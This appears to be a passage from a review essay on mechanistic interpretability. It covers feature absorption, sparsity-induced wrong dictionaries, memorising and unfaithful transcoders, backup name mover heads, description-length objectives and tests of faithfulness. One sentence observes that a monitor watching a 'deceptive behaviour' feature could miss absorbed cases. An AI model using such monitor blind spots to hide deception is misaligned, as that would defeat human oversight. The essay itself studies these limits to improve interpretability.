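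The researchers examined an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not respond to "short", although the model could name the word's first letter. A feature for "short" contained a component in the "starts with S" direction. Setting that feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, and the effect disappeared if the researchers first removed the S component. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in those with larger dictionaries or fewer active features. *Tree SAE* (2026), which tries to learn hierarchies of features, still uses their procedure to measure absorption.

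Absorption is a form of redundant storage, because the features for many separate words each store their own copy of "starts with S", which Quillian's tree would have stored once. The objective penalises active features but not copies in the dictionary, so it favours the opposite of cognitive economy. As a result, someone monitoring a "deceptive behaviour" feature could miss the cases that more specific features had absorbed.

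Allowing too few active features can make an autoencoder learn the wrong dictionary even when the features have no hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active per input. An autoencoder allowed 11 active features per input recovered all 50 exactly. An autoencoder allowed only five instead learned mixtures of features that tended to occur together. These mixtures gave a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 that the true dictionary gave under the same limit.

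Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity. By that standard, they would have rejected the correct dictionary here. The paper also proves that if too few features are active, training moves away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

An autoencoder can also mix features that rarely occur together. Its feature for French poetry might include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, since a text about one is unlikely to mention the other. In two small language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso got the best results on classification tests with about 200 active features, whereas many published autoencoders use fewer than 100. These results are less direct evidence than those from artificial data, because nobody knows the true features of the language models.

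### Memorising a data point

Olah's toy model shows sparsity distorting the description of a computation. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

For x = −3, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these units. Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), recur in about 5% of the training data. The layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder developed a feature especially for it, of the form

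p × ReLU(s(p·x) − b),

where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers, and s and b are adjustable.

With s = 1 and b = 2, for example, this feature returns exactly p when the input is p, and nothing when the first three numbers add up to 2 or less. The layer itself has three active units on p, and the memorising feature replaces them with one. Because p makes up 5% of the inputs, this saves an average of 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 active features per input. This saving was possible because the transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to p.

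The two mechanisms give the same output on p but different outputs on inputs close to it. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.9, the layer returns 0.9, 1 and 1 for the first three numbers. The memorising feature in the example receives a sum of 2.9 and returns 0.9 for all three.

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian of a layer is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the layer's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. The memorising feature has a Jacobian of nine ones, because each input affects all three outputs. Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training objective,

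‖J(layer) − J(transcoder)‖²,

which is 6 in this case. Calculating full Jacobians for a large model would take too much computation, so Olah compares how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in random directions. In the toy model this removed the memorising feature, although the ordinary features remained slightly distorted.

One weakness of Jacobian matching is that a transcoder could match the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because superposition probably adds small, irrelevant effects to the layer's own Jacobian. He describes the note as "very preliminary". The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still lists mechanistic faithfulness as a limitation of transcoders and Jacobian matching as one proposed solution.

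The example proves that a transcoder can memorise something the original layer did not, but it does not show how often this happens. Language models do memorise some passages, so a transcoder with a feature for one of them may be describing the model correctly.

Olah also gives a reason to expect only limited damage. An ordinary transcoder must match the model after every layer, so it would be hard for it to use a different algorithm. A sorting program that had to match another's memory after every step would face the same difficulty. A cross-layer transcoder must also match every layer's output, but it can produce that output from features much earlier in the model.

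### Two steps replaced by one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this in a network whose circuit the researchers built by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1 and XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Its first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1),

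g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1 and the other is 0. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines the results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

If both pairs differ, the sum inside is 2 − 1 and the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features served as a lookup table. Four of them recognised the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. Cutting the connection between the layers stops the original network from computing the answer, but someone reading the transcoder's circuit would conclude that the connection did not matter. Ordinary transcoders,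 whose features write only to their own layer, kept the second step.

The difference comes from the objective, which penalizes a feature once, however many layers it writes to. Some versions also penalize the strength of a feature's outgoing weights, but they measure it as the length of a single vector containing all those weights. A feature that writes equally strongly to four layers then incurs √4 = 2 times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while four separate features of that strength would incur four times the penalty.

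The evidence from language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas ordinary transcoders spread them fairly evenly across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the predicted word came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while with ordinary transcoders the contributions built up steadily through the model.

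The two kinds of transcoder also gave different explanations for one prediction. Gemma completes the standard software licence phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The cross-layer circuit looked like a lookup from words of the licence to "sell". In the ordinary transcoders' circuit, features for words about selling worked together with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening the verb features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

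This is some evidence that the verb features are real, since they affected text that the model could not have memorised. But the researchers accept that Gemma might complete the standard licence from memory. If so, the cross-layer circuit would describe that prediction correctly.

When the researchers posted the work online, one reader argued that a different mechanism matters only if it makes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example. A simple lookup table provides one. Suppose one of its features is ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which responds to only one of the 16 original inputs, and three similar features cover the other true cases. For a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1, the original network has e = 2 and returns 1, but all four lookup features return 0.

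One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two networks could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. A circuit that described repeated addition would be unfaithful to the second network, even though it predicted the right outputs. This seems right if the aim is to learn how a model works, though someone who only wants to predict its failures may not care.

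The original network computed the Boolean function in two steps, and the transcoder was supposed to reveal both. Missing the second step was therefore important, although another reader doubted this because a single layer could compute the function.

Penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to might fix this. One reader tried it on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how the active features were distributed, so this may not be enough.

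### Backup heads

Researchers can avoid invented features by looking for a circuit among the model's own parts, but they may then leave out parts that the model uses. An early example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and then "John gave a drink to" someone. The model has to name that person, and it strongly prefers "Mary" to "John".

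"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". It identifies a circuit of 26 attention heads that roughly carries out three steps: find the names, exclude the one that appears twice and copy the one that remains. The heads that do the copying are called name mover heads. Replacing their outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names reduced the model's preference for "Mary" by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

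Wang and colleagues called these replacements backup name mover heads. They suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, so that the network benefits from having spares. If they were right, training favoured redundancy in this case, and someone who expected the smallest sufficient circuit would have been wrong about what shaped the model.

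Comparing outputs would not have revealed the omission. The full model's preference for "Mary" had an average score of 3.56. The 26-head circuit's score differed from this by 0.46. A smaller circuit's score differed by only 0.1, even though it left out the backup heads and some heads that worked against the correct answer, all of which could affect the answer.

To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test, which disables the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checks whether the two still behave alike. The smaller circuit failed this test easily. The larger one passed when they chose heads at random or by type, but they also searched for difficult cases and found sets of heads that, when disabled, made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score.

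An incomplete circuit can still correctly describe an important part of the mechanism. This circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the text made GPT-2 give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with under 1% for the original sentences.

### Description length with constraints

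Some of these errors come from a poor measure of economy. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to judge autoencoders by description length instead of sparsity. If k out of D features are active, it takes about

k × (B + log₂ D)

bits to send them to someone who already has the dictionary. B is the number of bits for the strength of each active feature, and log₂ D bits are enough to identify it.

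For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active features out of 25,000, and 7 bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits, but the comparison favors the autoencoder because it preserves only 93% of the variation in the activations. A dictionary at the opposite extreme has a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but the formula gives about 2,006. (The larger figure seems to come from multiplying B by log₂ D instead of adding them.) At 2,006 bits, the description is still longer than the autoencoder's but shorter than the original activations. A better objection to this dictionary is that nobody could write down its 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and the formula does not count the dictionary's length.

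Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders directly on images of handwritten digits. Among those with equal reconstruction error, the sparsest had features that looked like whole digits, and the densest had features that looked like small fragments. The one with the shortest description had features like pen strokes, which different digits can share. The experiment did not involve another network's activations, so it is evidence about useful descriptions of images, not about mechanisms.

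Description length can also penalize feature absorption, if the code is suitable. The table uses the probabilities from Chanin and colleagues' toy model and assumes that each feature is either on or off.

| Arrangement | Average number of active features | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Both features, recorded independently | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Absorption | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| The general feature, then the specific one only if the general one is on | 0.30 | 0.99 |

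The hierarchical code gives the shortest description and keeps the general feature on whenever it should be. But if the code has to record the two features independently, absorption gives a shorter description than keeping both. Minimizing description length therefore corrects absorption only if someone has already chosen a code that can express hierarchies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that the method can't be used to choose the number of active features for a dictionary of fixed size, because it requires the candidates to have nearly equal reconstruction error.

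Even the best description of activations may not describe how the network computes them. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues therefore apply description length to the network's parameters. Their method splits the full set of parameters θ into components of the same size,

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

The components should add up to the original network's parameters. For any input, a few of them should be enough to reproduce the network's output. Each component should also be simple, which roughly means that it reads from and writes to few directions.

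Because the components must add up to θ, a preference for economy has less room to favour a false decomposition. In Olah's example, no unit of the original layer adds the first three numbers together. If one component added them to recognise p, another would have to cancel that addition. A false decomposition is still possible, but it lacks the easy simplification available to a separately trained transcoder.

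Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models, one of which had mechanisms spread across layers. They acknowledged that it needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey later developed a version called stochastic parameter decomposition, which estimates how important each component is for a given input. During training, it tests these estimates by weakening the supposedly unimportant components by random amounts. If the output changes, the estimates were wrong.

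Many different sets of components add up to the same parameters, and the method still chooses among them by simplicity. But every set must account for the parameters that produce the behaviour, which is a much stronger condition than reproducing the behaviour.

### What different tests can establish

Researchers often judge a replacement model by whether its outputs match the original's. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for its smallest language model predicted the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. On that basis, the paper rules out a poor decomposition as the reason it found no circuits of a certain kind in that model. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 layers in an image generator with transcoders, and judged the transcoders faithful enough for circuit analysis because the pictures were qualitatively the same.

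A close match shows that the replacement has kept most of the information the outputs depend on. The replacement may still use different steps, as the lookup table did even though it matched its network on every training input.

Some matches between a replacement model and the original are not evidence of how the original computes. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a model in which cross-layer transcoders fully replace the original layers makes the same top prediction as the original on only about 50% of prompts. When researchers trace a circuit for one prompt, they add correction terms for whatever the transcoders missed. The replacement then reproduces the model exactly on that prompt, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, but it would do so however bad the features were. The same survey reports a faithfulness score of 0.21 for the circuits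 of autoencoder features that Samuel Marks and colleagues interpreted, where 1 would mean that a circuit recovered the full model's performance.

New inputs provide a harder test. Dan Friedman and colleagues trained transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models by keeping only the main directions of variation in their activations or by grouping similar activations together. The simplified models matched the originals well on familiar kinds of input but less well on new kinds. Sometimes a simplified model failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly. Such a difference proves that the simplification lost or changed something. Agreement on new inputs rules out many rival mechanisms, including most lookup tables, but not a rival that computes the same function on every input, as the formula and loop machines do.

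Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that have the same outputs. They show that the behaviour depends on a part under the conditions of the test, which may differ from those in the intact model. For example, disabling the name mover heads causes backup heads to take over, which would suggest that the name mover heads hardly matter.

Interventions may also fail to identify a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit could reproduce a model's behaviour with no error, and that one circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also found that several algorithms could perfectly match a network's internal activity under the standard intervention tests, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of the activation space equally well.

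A later exercise with a tiny XOR network repeated the finding about circuits. The researchers checked every possible subcircuit and found several that gave the right answer for all four inputs. Some had the same number of connections in different arrangements, so choosing the smallest did not identify a single circuit. This resembles Quine's problem of equivalent grammars, except that the researchers could see and change every part of the system.

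Not all of these alternatives conflict. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of detail, so a circuit can have more than one. For example, a statement of what a circuit computes and a list of its steps can both be true. The conflict is serious when two explanations give different steps at the same level of detail. A researcher can then look for an intervention for which they predict different results, or accept both only for predicting and controlling the model, an option Méloux and colleagues discuss.

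Researchers can check an explanation directly only in a network whose mechanism they know. One clear failure in such a network shows that a method can't be trusted without further evidence. Success is harder to generalize to language models, because researchers tend to build toy models from the kind of parts their methods are designed to find. For instance, the artificial activations in *Sparse but Wrong* are sums of separate directions, one for each feature. But the language models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied represent numbers on circles, and a circle needs two directions that must be read together.
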